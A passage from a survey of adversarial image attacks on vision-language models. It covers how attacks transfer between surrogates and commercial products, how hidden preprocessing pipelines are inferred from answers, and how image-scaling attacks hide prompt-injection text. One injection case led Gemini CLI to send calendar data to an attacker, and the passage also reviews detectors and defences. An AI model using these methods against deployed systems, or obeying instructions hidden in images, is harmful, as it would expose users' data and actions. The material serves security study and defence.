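| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 35% | 20% | 6% |

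The success rate of over 90% in the paper's subtitle applies only to the three OpenAI models. The same images succeeded about a third of the time on Anthropic's models. With 100 images, the standard error of each rate is up to 5 percentage points, so the table doesn't establish that Claude 3.7 is easier to fool than Claude 3.5. It also doesn't show any effect of step-by-step reasoning. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning doesn't help because it happens in text, after the model has misread the image, and because the paired versions probably share their vision components.

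A similarity threshold of 0.3 is lenient. The judge is told to score two descriptions from 0.3 to 0.5 if they share a general theme but are not highly similar, and from 0.5 to 0.7 if they have the same subject. Li and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 images and reported success rates at several thresholds. At 0.3, the rates were 86.8% for GPT-4o, 76.3% for Gemini 2.0 and 19.4% for Claude 3.5. At 0.5, they were 61.4%, 44.4% and 5.5%. The attack clearly works on GPT-4o and Gemini at both thresholds, but whether it works on Claude depends on the threshold used.

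The products also differed more when the perturbation was smaller:

| Perturbation budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, GPT-4o is still highly vulnerable, while Claude 3.5 looks almost immune. A researcher who tested only one of them would therefore reach very different conclusions about how well such attacks transfer, depending on which model they chose.

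### Choosing the surrogates

The choice of surrogates also affects how robust a product appears. Li and colleagues removed each of their three CLIP encoders in turn. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 divide an image into patches 32 and 16 pixels wide, respectively. ViT-g/14 uses 14-pixel patches and was trained on a different collection of web images.

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
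| All three | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| Without ViT-B/32 | 91% | 81% | 3% |
| Without ViT-B/16 | 85% | 76% | 17% |
| Without ViT-g/14 | 66% | 39% | 17% |

(Claude's rate with all three is 26% here and 29% in the main results because the attack took steps of a different size.)

Without ViT-B/32, the attack almost stops working on Claude 3.5 but remains about as effective on GPT-4o and Gemini. If Li and colleagues had never included that encoder, they could reasonably have concluded that Claude 3.5 was resistant to this kind of attack. They suggest that Claude responds more to an image's overall structure, which ViT-B/32 captures better with its large patches, while GPT-4o and Gemini respond more to fine detail. The results fit this explanation, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic doesn't publish details of Claude's encoder. When Li and colleagues replaced one CLIP encoder with BLIP-2,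 an older vision-language model, the attack became more effective on GPT-4o and Gemini and less effective on Claude.

A second surrogate also made a large difference in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026), which attacks models that shop for a user by looking at screenshots. Each of its 200 simulated scenarios shows a cheap product and an expensive one, and the user wants the cheapest. The attacker is a merchant who has altered the photograph of the expensive product, within a perturbation budget of 8/255, so that the model will select it.

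| Condition | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Visible "Best Deal" label | 19% | 15% | 13% |
| Image built on one surrogate | 13% | 11% | 9% |
| Image built on two surrogates | 41% | 39% | 35% |

With Qwen-VL as the only surrogate, the hidden perturbation did worse than writing an advertisement on the picture. Adding LLaVA-1.6 as a second surrogate roughly tripled or quadrupled its success. The test was easier for the attacker than a real shop would be, because the model made a single choice from one screenshot and the attacker knew the page layout in advance.

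Going from one surrogate to eight had not helped jailbreaks transfer unless the surrogates were near copies of the target. These attacks on how a model perceives an image, however, needed only two or three fairly ordinary surrogates to transfer to products whose design the attacker didn't know.

Qian and Kang published their paper in 2026 but tested commercial models from 2024. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025. None of these rates was measured on a commercial model released in 2026, so they don't show how often the attacks succeed on current products.

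### Transfer between model families

With open models, researchers can compare transfer in both directions. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this with four models that match pictures to captions instead of writing text. Two of them, ALBEF and TCL, have layers that combine image and text information. The other two are versions of CLIP, which encodes images and text separately. One version uses a vision transformer for images and the other uses a convolutional network.

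The attacks were untargeted. An attack succeeded if a model had ranked a correct caption first for the clean picture and no longer did so for the altered one. These are the success rates on MSCOCO photographs for images built with PGD, the standard gradient attack, at 8/255:

| Built on | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP with transformer | CLIP with convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 94.8% | 33.8% | 21.9% | 24.0% |
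| TCL | 40.4% | 98.2% | 21.7% | 24.1% |
| CLIP with transformer | 10.0% | 12.5% | 82.6% | 21.9% |
| CLIP with convolutional network | 8.0% | 11.6% | 13.5% | 92.5% |

Every attack loses more than half its strength on any model other than its surrogate, though it generally keeps more on a model from the same family. For example, images built on ALBEF succeed more often on TCL than on either version of CLIP. Similarity between models can't fully explain transfer, because success rates also depend on which model is the surrogate. ALBEF's images work on the CLIP transformer 21.9% of the time, while the CLIP transformer's images work on ALBEF only 10.0% of the time. The versions of CLIP may be easier to attack, since BERT-Attack, which changes only the caption, succeeds on them about twice as often as on ALBEF and TCL.

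Transfer also depends on the choice of photographs. On Flickr30K, another set of captioned photographs, images built on ALBEF succeeded 92.2% of the time on ALBEF, 24.5% on TCL, 11.0% on the CLIP transformer and 14.3% on the CLIP convolutional network. The success rate on ALBEF was almost as high as with the earlier set, but the rate on the CLIP transformer was half what it had been.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the losses arise because a gradient attack partly reflects quirks of its surrogate that have little to do with the picture. They estimated those quirks by attacking a nearly meaningless image, the average of the dataset with a little noise added. They then removed the matching part of the gradient from the real attack. On Flickr30K, this raised the success of ALBEF's attacks on the CLIP transformer from 56.9% to 70.1%, and on the CLIP convolutional network from 59.3% to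 70.9%. Success on TCL, a model related to ALBEF, fell slightly, from 93.3% to 91.9%, as one would expect if related models share some quirks. However, the paper's main table gives 97.7% for TCL under what appear to be the same settings, so the fall may not be real.

These figures are much higher than PGD's partly because the newer attack also replaces one word of the caption. On MSCOCO, the full attack built on ALBEF succeeded 83.9% of the time on the CLIP transformer, compared with 21.9% for PGD. But BERT-Attack, which changes only the caption, reached 45.2%. Comparing the newer attack with and without its gradient correction is fairer, because both versions change the image and the caption.

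### Do the encoders need a common ancestor?

Many vision-language models have encoders from the CLIP family, which might explain why adversarial images built on CLIP work against so many of them. Qian and Kang tried their shopping attack on four encoders. It succeeded 82% of the time with CLIP, 52% with EVA-CLIP, 45% with SigLIP and 39% with InternViT, the encoder from the InternVL family.

Qian and Kang call this a preliminary probe and say the values are indicative, not definitive, estimates of transfer between encoders. They note that they optimised the attack for CLIP-based encoders and that SigLIP and InternViT are the only true non-CLIP encoders in the comparison. If each rate came from all 200 scenarios, the standard error of the 7-point difference between EVA-CLIP and SigLIP would be about 5 points, so the order of the three lowest rates is uncertain.

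The 82% for CLIP also equals the paper's white-box result on an agent that runs on Qwen-VL-Chat. If both figures come from the same measurement, the drop to 52% or less combines the effects of changing the encoder and losing white-box access, and the probe can't separate them. The label would also be wrong, because Qian and Kang call the reference encoder CLIP-ViT-L/14, while Schaeffer et al. list Qwen-VL-Chat's encoder as a larger one from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP.

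Despite these doubts, the probe suggests that a common ancestor helps an attack transfer but isn't necessary, since the attack still worked on InternViT more than a third of the time. For jailbreaks, Schaeffer et al. found that even sharing an encoder was not enough. The two findings are compatible if an image can mislead many encoders in a similar way but can't easily control what different language models do with the encoder's output.

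### Why misreadings transfer and jailbreaks mostly don't

The two sets of results differ most obviously in the attacker's goal. M-Attack only needs to change the encoder's output, and the target's language model then describes the wrong picture as it would any other. A jailbreak image has to make the language model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and it can do this only through a connector that the attacker has never seen.

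Earlier work gives this explanation some support. Schaeffer et al. surveyed attacks from 2023 and 2024 and recorded whether each had transferred. The two papers on misclassification with clear results both reported transfer. Of the papers only on jailbreaks, two found no transfer, one had mixed results and one claimed success. Results for attacks meant to force a particular output were split. But these papers also differ in their models, methods and scoring, so the pattern could have other causes.

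Qian and Kang's attack falls between the two goals. It pushes the surrogate towards a particular action, as a jailbreak pushes it towards a particular reply, and it also moves the encoder's vectors towards those of cheap products. In white-box tests, each part alone succeeded less than half the time, while the two together succeeded 82% of the time. The researchers didn't report how well each part transferred alone, so it's unclear whether the attack transfers because of the change to the encoder's vectors.

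Different scoring rules explain some of the disagreement. Niu et al. claimed in 2024 that jailbreak images built on three versions of one open model transferred to several others. Schaeffer et al. point out that Niu et al. counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, even if the reply was nonsense. Niu et al. also had no baseline without the attack. When Schaeffer et al. gave one of the target models the published example request without an image, it produced almost the same harmful reply.

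A strict rule can't explain all the failures that Schaeffer et al. found, though. Cross-entropy also showed no useful transfer to models outside the attacked group, although it doesn't depend on a judge or a threshold and would reveal even a small shift towards the prepared replies.

For misreadings, scoring can change which product looks more robust. Yu and colleagues used ALBEF to build an attack and tested it on captions written by five other models. It succeeded on 67.7% of images for Claude 3.5, 67.5% for GPT-4o, 62.4% for GPT-4o-mini, 30.8% for Qwen2-VL and 10.5% for BLIP-2. Claude and GPT-4o were about equal in this test, whereas M-Attack fooled GPT-4o three times as often as Claude. Yu and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the caption's CLIP match score was below the average for captions of unattacked images. About half of the captions for unattacked images would normally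 fall below that average too, but the main results don't report this baseline. The rates for BLIP-2 and Qwen2-VL are well below half, which is hard to reconcile with the rule as stated. The figures show that the new attack did better than an older one on all five models, but not how often it fooled any of them.

A targeted attack that fails can still make a model's description worse. Li and colleagues examined images from three older attacks that had failed to make a commercial model describe the target picture. Gemini 2.0 described between 45% and 76% of these images in vague terms such as "blurry" or "abstract", compared with 6% to 21% for GPT-4o. Some of these failures might have counted as successes under an untargeted rule.

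Schaeffer et al. offer two explanations for their results. One is that an image gives the attacker so much freedom that the attack may settle on a version that works only on its surrogates. A text attack that chooses 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10^104 possible strings, while a 512×512 image has about 10^1,900,000 possible versions. They didn't test this explanation, and freedom alone can't account for the results. Even with the 16/255 limit, M-Attack can choose from up to about 10^228,000 versions of a 224×224 image, and its images transfer well to GPT-4o.

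The researchers' other explanation is that training the connector alone first has much the same effect as starting it from different weights. This two-stage training was the only change between closely related models that stopped transfer completely. The two-stage model also had more training overall, but so did the models trained on additional data, and the attack partly worked on those. This comparison is the closest to a direct test of the connector's role, and its result agrees with the geometric account, in which each connector maps the same image to different vectors. But it covers only one pair of training procedures, and the researchers didn't vary the connector by itself.

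Some of the failures may also be due to the attack method. AttackVLM, an older embedding-matching attack with a single surrogate, succeeded on GPT-4o 2% of the time, while M-Attack succeeded 95% on the same 100 photographs and under the same rule. Anyone who had tried only AttackVLM could have concluded that misreadings don't transfer to commercial models. Schaeffer et al. say that they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and that these might have changed their findings. They don't claim that transferable jailbreak images are impossible.

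A researcher could separate these explanations by building both kinds of image on the same Prismatic models, with the same budget, and testing them on the same targets. If the misreadings transferred and the jailbreaks did not, the attacker's goal would be responsible. If neither transferred, the difference would more likely come from the choice of surrogates and targets or from the strength of the attack.

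## Tests of hidden image pipelines in deployed products

Attackers have found GPT-4o much easier to fool with altered images than Claude. The transfer studies can't show how much of that difference comes from the networks and how much from the software that prepares the images, because neither company publishes its encoder or its full preprocessing code. In 2026, Hu and colleagues inferred part of each hidden pipeline from the models' answers alone, then tuned attack images to one pipeline or the other.

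### Counting errors that reveal the patch size

Hu and colleagues showed the models pictures of a square grid of coloured cells, usually six per side, and asked how many cells there were per side. Each cell had one of eight strong colours, picked at random. With many more colours, a model could find the answer by counting the different colours in one row, and with too few it tended to guess. The researchers varied the cell width, D, and measured accuracy at each width.

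People can do this at a glance. The models failed at certain widths, even though the picture was equally sharp at all widths. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy dropped when D was 28, 42, 56, 70 or 84 pixels, all multiples of 14.

Hu and colleagues attribute the drops to how the encoder divides the image into patches. If cells are 42 pixels wide and patches are 14, exactly three patches fit across a cell, so every edge between cells is also an edge between patches, and each patch has a single colour. If cells are 45 pixels wide, many patches contain parts of two cells, and the encoder's first layer can detect the contrast.

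The researchers say the cell edges are erased, which is a slight overstatement. A red patch next to a blue one still shows that an edge lies between them, and later layers could compare the two. But the inference depends only on the drops occurring at multiples of the patch size, whatever the reason.

The spacing between drops equals the patch size only if the cells reach the encoder at their original size. Under fixed resolution they don't. A grid of six cells that fills the whole picture always ends up S pixels wide, where S is the internal resolution, so every cell becomes S/6 pixels wide whatever D was, and the pattern disappears. Hu and colleagues restored it by placing the grid in the top-left corner of a larger blank canvas with a fixed width L. The pipeline scales the whole canvas by S/L, so a cell of width D arrives with width D × S/L. With patch size P, the edges line up when

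D × S/L = kP, or D = k × PL/S, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The spacing between drops is therefore

T = PL/S

The researchers choose L and measure T, which gives them S/P = L/T, the number of patches along each side of the internal image. They can't determine S or P separately from this ratio alone.

### The settings of GPT-4o

GPT-4o (2024) showed no regular drops in accuracy without the canvas, which suggested that it processes images at a fixed resolution. On a 448-pixel canvas, its accuracy dropped at widths of 28, 42, 56 and 70 pixels. These widths are 14 pixels apart, so S/P = 448/14 = 32. This ratio predicts spacings of 15, 16 and 17 pixels on canvases of 480, 512 and 544 pixels, and Hu and colleagues found all three.

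They also tested the spacings by shuffling the accuracies to see how often chance would produce such a large drop. On the 448-pixel canvas, a spacing of 21 passed this test as well as 14 did, partly because every second multiple of 21 is also a multiple of 14. On the 544-pixel canvas, the p-value for 17 was 0.01, which would be weak evidence if the researchers had picked the best of many candidates. But they could already predict the spacing on the other three canvases from the first, and the agreement across all four is hard to explain by chance.

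A ratio of 32 fits several pairs of S and P, including 448 and 14, 480 and 15, 512 and 16, and 544 and 17. To choose between them, the researchers asked GPT-4o about roughly 1,200 pictures, first at their original size and then after resizing each picture to one of the candidate sizes. A picture that already has the internal size isn't resized again, so GPT-4o's answer should match its answer for the original more often.

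When 512 was compared with 448, there were 320 pictures for which only the 512-pixel version matched the original answer and 109 for which only the 448-pixel version did. For the other 771, both matched or neither did. If the two sizes were equally good, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √(320 + 109), or about 20.7. The observed difference of 211 is about ten times as large. The 512-pixel version beat the 480- and 544-pixel versions just as clearly, while the differences among the other three sizes were at most 1.2 standard deviations. Hu and colleagues therefore infer that S = 512 and P = 512/32 = 16.

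### Checks on open models and against documentation

Anyone can check the method's results for open models against the models' published settings. Qwen3-VL 30B's accuracy dropped at 48, 64 and 80 pixels, which gives the correct patch size of 16. Qwen2.5-VL 72B was less accurate overall and its drops were wider, but its true patch size of 14 still fitted them best.

InternVL 3.5 is the closest open counterpart to GPT-4o. Like GPT-4o, it showed no pattern without a canvas and had spacings of 14 and 16 on canvases of 448 and 512 pixels. Only the consistency test distinguished the two models, and it correctly gave 448 for InternVL. The value of 512 for GPT-4o therefore depends on a test that the researchers report checking on one open model, whose settings they could look up beforehand.

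For closed models, the settings remain inferences, but the developers' own documentation now supports some of them.

| Model | Inferred resizing | Inferred patch size | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 30B | Dynamic | 16 | Patch size of 16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Dynamic | 14 | Patch size of 14 |
| Claude 3.7 and 4.5 | Dynamic | 14 | Blocks of 28×28 pixels |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Dynamic | 16 | Blocks of 32×32 pixels |
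| GPT-4o | Fixed, 512 pixels | 16 | Tiles of 512×512 pixels |

According to Anthropic's *Vision* documentation, each 28×28 block of an image counts as one visual token. OpenAI calculates prices from 32×32 blocks, which it calls patches. These blocks are twice as wide as the inferred patches, which are 14 pixels wide for Claude and 16 for GPT-4.1-mini. The Qwen models have the same ratio because their connectors merge 2×2 patches into one token. Claude and GPT-4.1-mini may do the same, though neither company confirms it. The accuracy drops suggest that the smaller numbers are the actual patch sizes, because Claude's accuracy also fell at 42 and 70 pixels, which aren't multiples of 28, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell at 48 and 80, which aren't multiples of 32.

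The evidence for GPT-4o is mixed. Hu and colleagues mostly used the API's "low" detail setting. According to a user's post in OpenAI's forum, *Using the Vision API*, OpenAI's documentation described this setting as shrinking an image to 512 pixels on its longest side, which agrees with S = 512. However, a spacing of 14 on the 448-pixel canvas fits a patch size of 16 only if the pipeline enlarged the canvas to 512 pixels; otherwise the spacing would have been 16. Under OpenAI's current pricing rules for GPT-4o's high-detail setting, smaller images keep their size. Low detail may work differently, or a later step that those rules omit may enlarge the image.

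Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the pipeline doesn't crop the picture and, for fixed resolution, uses a single internal size. Random resizing, or cropping that depends on the picture's content, could make the settings impossible to identify. The full test took about 48,000 queries per configuration, but they estimate that a smaller version, with 200 pictures for each cell width, would show the same pattern and cost $10 to $50.

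### Different sizes for the same photograph

Testers no longer need such experiments to learn the size at which many products process an image. In October 2025, Anthropic gave approximate limits of 1,568 pixels on the long side and about 1,600 tokens. Its current documentation, *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, gives the exact rule and code to reproduce it. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards accept up to 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 tokens, and older models accept up to 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. The API shrinks a larger image to the largest size that satisfies both limits, then pads the right and bottom edges to a multiple of 28 pixels. Padding doesn't change the scale, which is consistent with the regular spacing that Hu and colleagues saw in Claude.

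OpenAI's rules depend on the model and the level of detail the user requests. The table applies both companies' rules to a 4000×3000-pixel photograph.

| Model and setting | Size after resizing | Reduction of each side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 1024×768 | 3.9 times |
| GPT-5.4, default | About 1830×1375 | 2.2 times |
| GPT-5.5, default | About 3670×2750 | 1.1 times |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 4000×3000 | None |
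| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 512×384 | 7.8 times |
| Claude before version 4.7 | 1269×952 | 3.2 times |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2212×1659 | 1.8 times |

GPT-4o's pipeline shrinks this photograph considerably, which could erase a small perturbation, while GPT-6 Astra's keeps it at full size. A tester who compares the two models' robustness at their default settings is therefore also comparing their pipelines. Pipelines can differ even between models released together. OpenAI divides images into 512-pixel tiles for GPT-4.1 but counts 32-pixel blocks for GPT-4.1-mini.

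The documented rules cover only part of the pipeline. Neither company specifies which resampling filter its servers use, and an app may resize an image before sending it to the API. Researchers who publish a test of a commercial model could at least record the submitted image size, the detail setting and the date.

### Attack images tuned to one pipeline

Hu and colleagues next tested whether knowing the pipeline helps an attacker. They used 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition, each with a true category and a target category that the attacker wants the model to report. They built the attack images on three open CLIP-type and SigLIP-type encoders, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 then described each image, and GPT-4.1 judged whether the description matched the target category. Descriptions that fitted both categories didn't count as successes.

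The baseline attack did not account for the products' pipelines. The tuned versions were designed to succeed when the image passed through one product's inferred pipeline and fail when it passed through the other's.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA-CWA, an older attack | 42.3% | 9.1% |
| AnyAttack, an older attack | 36.3% | 7.8% |
| Baseline | 78.5% | 13.5% |
| Tuned to GPT-4o's pipeline | 86.5% | 4.5% |
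| Tuned to Claude's pipeline | 62.5% | 18.5% |

Tuning images to each product's inferred pipeline settings raised their success by 8 points on GPT-4o and 5 points on Claude. With 1,000 images, these gains are about five and three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Images tuned for one product also became less effective on the other. This pattern supports the inferred settings, because tuning to the wrong ones would probably not have produced it.

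But the gains are small compared with the difference between the products. Images tuned to work on Claude and fail on GPT-4o still succeeded 62.5% of the time on GPT-4o and only 18.5% of the time on Claude. The pipeline is evidently one of several causes of that difference.

The choice of surrogates can matter more. When Li and colleagues left out one CLIP encoder, their attack almost stopped working on Claude 3.5. Claude's encoder may resemble the available open encoders less than GPT-4o's does. Differences in how the two language models use doubtful visual information could also contribute.

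The experiment doesn't fully isolate the value of knowing the pipeline. Each tuned attack had to succeed on one product and fail on the other, and the second requirement may have reduced its success on the first. An attack designed only to succeed through the target's pipeline might have gained more than 8 or 5 points, but Hu and colleagues don't report one. They also used random crops to construct the baseline images, which may therefore have already been fairly tolerant of changes in scale.

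### When an attacker ignores the pipeline

Preprocessing made a much larger difference in Sitawarin and colleagues' 2022 experiments on image classifiers. Without a surrogate model, the attackers sent many slightly different images to the target and used the returned labels to find a small perturbation that changed the answer. A single preprocessing step could make the perturbation they needed up to seven times larger.

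An attack wastes queries when it ignores preprocessing. For example, if the pipeline crops away an image's border, changes there can't affect the label, but the attacker keeps trying them. In one test, the pipeline cropped a 256-pixel image to 224 pixels, and attacks that ignored this needed perturbations 8 to 16% larger. That is about the increase one would expect if they spread part of each perturbation over the lost border.

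In the tests with resizing and with JPEG compression, the attacks stopped improving after about 10,000 queries, so more queries did not help attacks that ignored the preprocessing match those that accounted for it. For resizing, knowing the pipeline also mattered more than the choice of attack, since even the weakest attack that used this knowledge beat every attack that didn't. Accounting for the preprocessing brought similar gains on two other classifiers. It reduced the required perturbation from 134.2 to 32.3 on EfficientNetV2-Tiny behind a resizing step, and from 95.9 to 48.1 on DeiT3-Small behind JPEG compression.

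A product can look robust just because the tester attacked it as if it had no preprocessing. This protection is weak if an attacker can discover the pipeline, which Sitawarin and colleagues did with few queries on public classifiers hosted by Hugging Face. Their method guesses a pipeline, changes an image in a way that this pipeline would remove, and checks whether the label stays the same. Identifying a resizing step took 632 queries on average when they considered every size from 200 to 800 pixels, but about 49 when they considered just the common sizes. Cropping took 52 and JPEG compression 70.

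These numbers don't carry over directly to vision-language models. The method relies on images so close to the boundary between two labels that changing one pixel by one brightness level can switch the answer. A classifier gives the same image the same label every time, but Hu and colleagues found that the answers of closed vision-language models can vary even at settings meant to prevent it. This may be one reason their own method needed thousands of queries.

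### Pictures that change when a program shrinks them

Resizing hinders the attacks described above, but an image-scaling attack relies on it to turn one picture into another. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao et al., 2019) presented such attacks, and *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring et al., 2020) analysed their cause and how to prevent them.

The early targets were mostly classifiers that required a small, fixed input size. An attacker could make a classifier see a picture of any chosen class, or hide manipulated pictures in its training data. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* points out that the attack doesn't depend on the model. The model receives an ordinary picture and may interpret it correctly, so a more robust encoder doesn't protect against the attack. The same image works on any model that receives it through the same resizing routine.

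Conversely, the attack can fail on the same model if the resizing routine changes. Nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing weight pixels differently, so an image made for one may not produce the hidden content under another. The library also matters, since at certain reduction ratios OpenCV and TensorFlow can compute each output pixel from a single source pixel even when set to a smoother method.

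In August 2025, the security consultancy Trail of Bits applied the idea to products built on vision-language models. Its *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* reports successful attacks on Google's command-line assistant Gemini CLI, Gemini's web interface and API, the developer platform Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's AI product. The images hid a written instruction that the model might follow, an attack known as prompt injection.

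In the most serious case, a user gave Gemini CLI a harmless-looking picture, and the assistant sent the user's calendar data to the attacker. The attack also depended on Gemini CLI's connection to Zapier, a service that links apps, because the default configuration for that connection allowed actions without asking the user. Gemini CLI showed no preview of the image. Vertex AI Studio showed the full-size picture instead of the smaller one that the model received.

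Trail of Bits had to identify each system's resizing algorithm and implementation before attacking it, which agrees with the account above. The firm gives no success rates, so its demonstrations show that the attack was possible on these products but not how often it would work.

*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025), which is unrelated to Meta's model of the same name, describes an attack that adjusts the picture according to the target's replies. It reports success in 84.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 32.1% for fixed pictures. One would expect such a difference if the fixed pictures often didn't suit the target's resizing, but the result covers only one model.

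### Hidden text in newer products

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, tested more recent models with images that carry text in their coarse structure. Fine texture obscures the text at full size, but the text becomes readable when the image is very small. The older attacks instead control the few pixels that a resizing routine keeps.

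The researchers made 300 images of 512×512 pixels and shrank copies of them themselves. They asked each model what text it could see in both versions, and counted an attack as successful if the model reported the hidden instruction only for the smaller one. At 64 pixels, the success rate was 60.3% on GPT-4o, 57.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 62.7% on Qwen3.5-Plus and 54.3% on Gemini 3 Flash.

These four models differ by only about 8 points, whereas the baseline attack of Hu and colleagues left a gap of 65 points between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. The two tasks are very different, but the contrast makes sense because a perturbation has to exploit a weakness that the target's encoder shares with the surrogates. Hidden text works if the model can read small, blurred words, and all four could often do that once the researchers had shrunk the images for them.

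The average success rate across the four models fell as the final image size increased, from 58.8% at 64 pixels to 17.7% at 128, 6.9% at 224 and 5.6% at 336. Under Anthropic's documented rules, a 512-pixel image would reach Claude Sonnet 4.6 without shrinking, so the rate at 64 pixels is a stress test and doesn't estimate the danger of uploading such an image. Some documented settings, such as low detail on GPT-6 Astra, do shrink large images by a similar factor, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test images that end up at 512 pixels.

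A model may also read a hidden instruction without obeying it. When the researchers placed the images on web pages that AI agents were using, the agents noticed the hidden instructions more often than without the attack, but did what the attacker wanted in only about 4% of trials.

None of these studies tested the products with the largest documented image sizes, GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models from version 4.7 onwards.

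### Preventing and detecting scaling attacks

A developer can defend against the older attacks by switching to a resizing algorithm that gives every pixel equal weight, such as area scaling, or by restoring suspicious pixels from their neighbours before resizing. Quiring and colleagues found both effective. Trail of Bits nevertheless advises against relying on the choice of algorithm, because scaling attacks aren't limited to the three common algorithms. The results of Zhao and colleagues support this advice. Coarse structure survives averaging, and the five general image transformations they tried as defences gave little protection.

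Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. If a product has to transform an image, it should show the user the version that the model will receive. Most importantly, according to the firm, text in an image should never be able to trigger a sensitive action unless the user explicitly confirms it. Such a confirmation step would have stopped the calendar theft, whatever the picture contained.

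Detection is useful where a developer can't change the pipeline. The older attacks alter pixels at regular intervals, which leaves a recognisable pattern in the image's frequency spectrum. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks* (2023) reports that a detector based on this pattern caught every attack that replaced the whole picture and 90% of those that changed only a small area. Attackers who knew about the detector could evade it, but a second detector, which compares neighbouring pixels, was harder for them to evade. The paper therefore recommends using both.

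Zhao and colleagues built a detector, ScaleGuard, for their own attack. It checks whether a model reads an image consistently at several sizes. ScaleGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. When the attackers adapted their images to the detector, the rate fell from 42.5% to 15.0%. ScaleGuard rejected none of the matching clean images. The test allowed only one round of adaptation, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

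Some current products already let developers avoid shrinking oversized images, as Trail of Bits recommends. Claude's API has an option to reject these images instead. Anthropic offers it so that coordinates in the model's answers match the submitted picture, but it also removes the resizing step that a scaling attack needs. GPT-6 Astra's default setting has nearly the same effect, since it keeps an image's size unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels and rejects images with more than 30,000 blocks. Neither setting helps if an app shrinks the picture before sending it to the API.

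## Defences tested on other models, pipelines and attacks

Researchers usually test a defence on one model, with one pipeline, against existing attacks. The result may not hold once an attacker knows about the defence or a developer adds it to a different model. Defences that only alter the image have mostly done badly when researchers retested them against better-informed attackers. Encoders trained on attacked images have kept part of their advantage. Rewording the prompt has brought some of the largest recoveries, but apparently in a much easier test.

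### Compressing and rescaling the image

Compressing or rescaling an image can weaken a perturbation, so researchers have tried both as defences. Developers can add them to any model without retraining it.

In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five defences that alter an image before it reaches the classifier, in this case ResNet-50. Three of the defences were rounding each colour to 3 bits (eight levels), saving the image as a JPEG at quality 75, and averaging the classifier's predictions over 30 enlarged random crops. The other two rebuilt the image from a random selection of its pixels or from small patches of clean photographs. The attacker had the classifier's weights but didn't know about the defence, a setting the researchers call grey-box.

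Without a defence, nearly all the attacks succeeded. With random cropping, the classifier was right on 40–60% of the attacked images, compared with 76% of clean ones. With the two methods that rebuild the image, it was right on 30–40% of the attacked images. Guo and colleagues argued that these two methods would be hard to circumvent because they are random and have no usable gradient.

*SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) presents a defence based on JPEG compression. It compresses each 8×8 block of the image at a randomly chosen quality and combines several classifiers trained on compressed images. In the paper's grey-box tests, ordinary JPEG compression alone undid up to 98% of the attacks. Das and colleagues attribute this to JPEG discarding fine detail, where perturbations tend to lie.

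The 98% figure is for DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The resulting image lies just across the boundary between two labels, so almost any disturbance can push it back. JPEG compression recovered less accuracy when attacks used larger perturbations. Das and colleagues' three scenarios do not include an attacker who has the model's weights and also knows about the defence.

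### Protection that came from a blocked gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on "obfuscated gradients". These defences stopped the attacker's gradient calculation from working, but images that fooled the model still existed. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

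For JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, they computed the gradient with the identity function in place of the transformation, which works because the transformed image is close to the original. For random transformations, they averaged the gradient over many random draws (expectation over transformation). The resulting image is optimised to fool the model under most crops or sizes, so it usually works whichever one the defence picks.

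Athalye and colleagues reproduced the results of Guo and colleagues on another classifier, Inception V3, where the strongest defences kept over 60% accuracy. Their own attack reduced accuracy to 0% at the smallest perturbation that Guo and colleagues considered. It also made the classifier give the attacker's chosen label every time.

Another of the nine defences, by Xie et al., randomly resized and padded each picture. Xie et al. attacked it using a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, which left 32.8% accuracy, and said that attacking over many more was computationally impossible. A later attack that averaged over random sizes and positions reduced accuracy to 0%.

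Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for the two defences based on adversarial training. One still classified 47% of small images correctly at a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

### Attacks built for a defence that is absent

An attack designed for a defence can also fail when the target doesn't have that defence. Addad, Kodjabachian and Meyer (2018), in *Clipping Free Attacks Against Artificial Neural Networks*, attacked Inception V3 behind a filter that replaces each pixel with the average of a 3×3 block. With changes of at most four brightness levels, the model gave 95.4% of the images the attacker's chosen label. Without the filter, it gave 3.2% of the same images that label.

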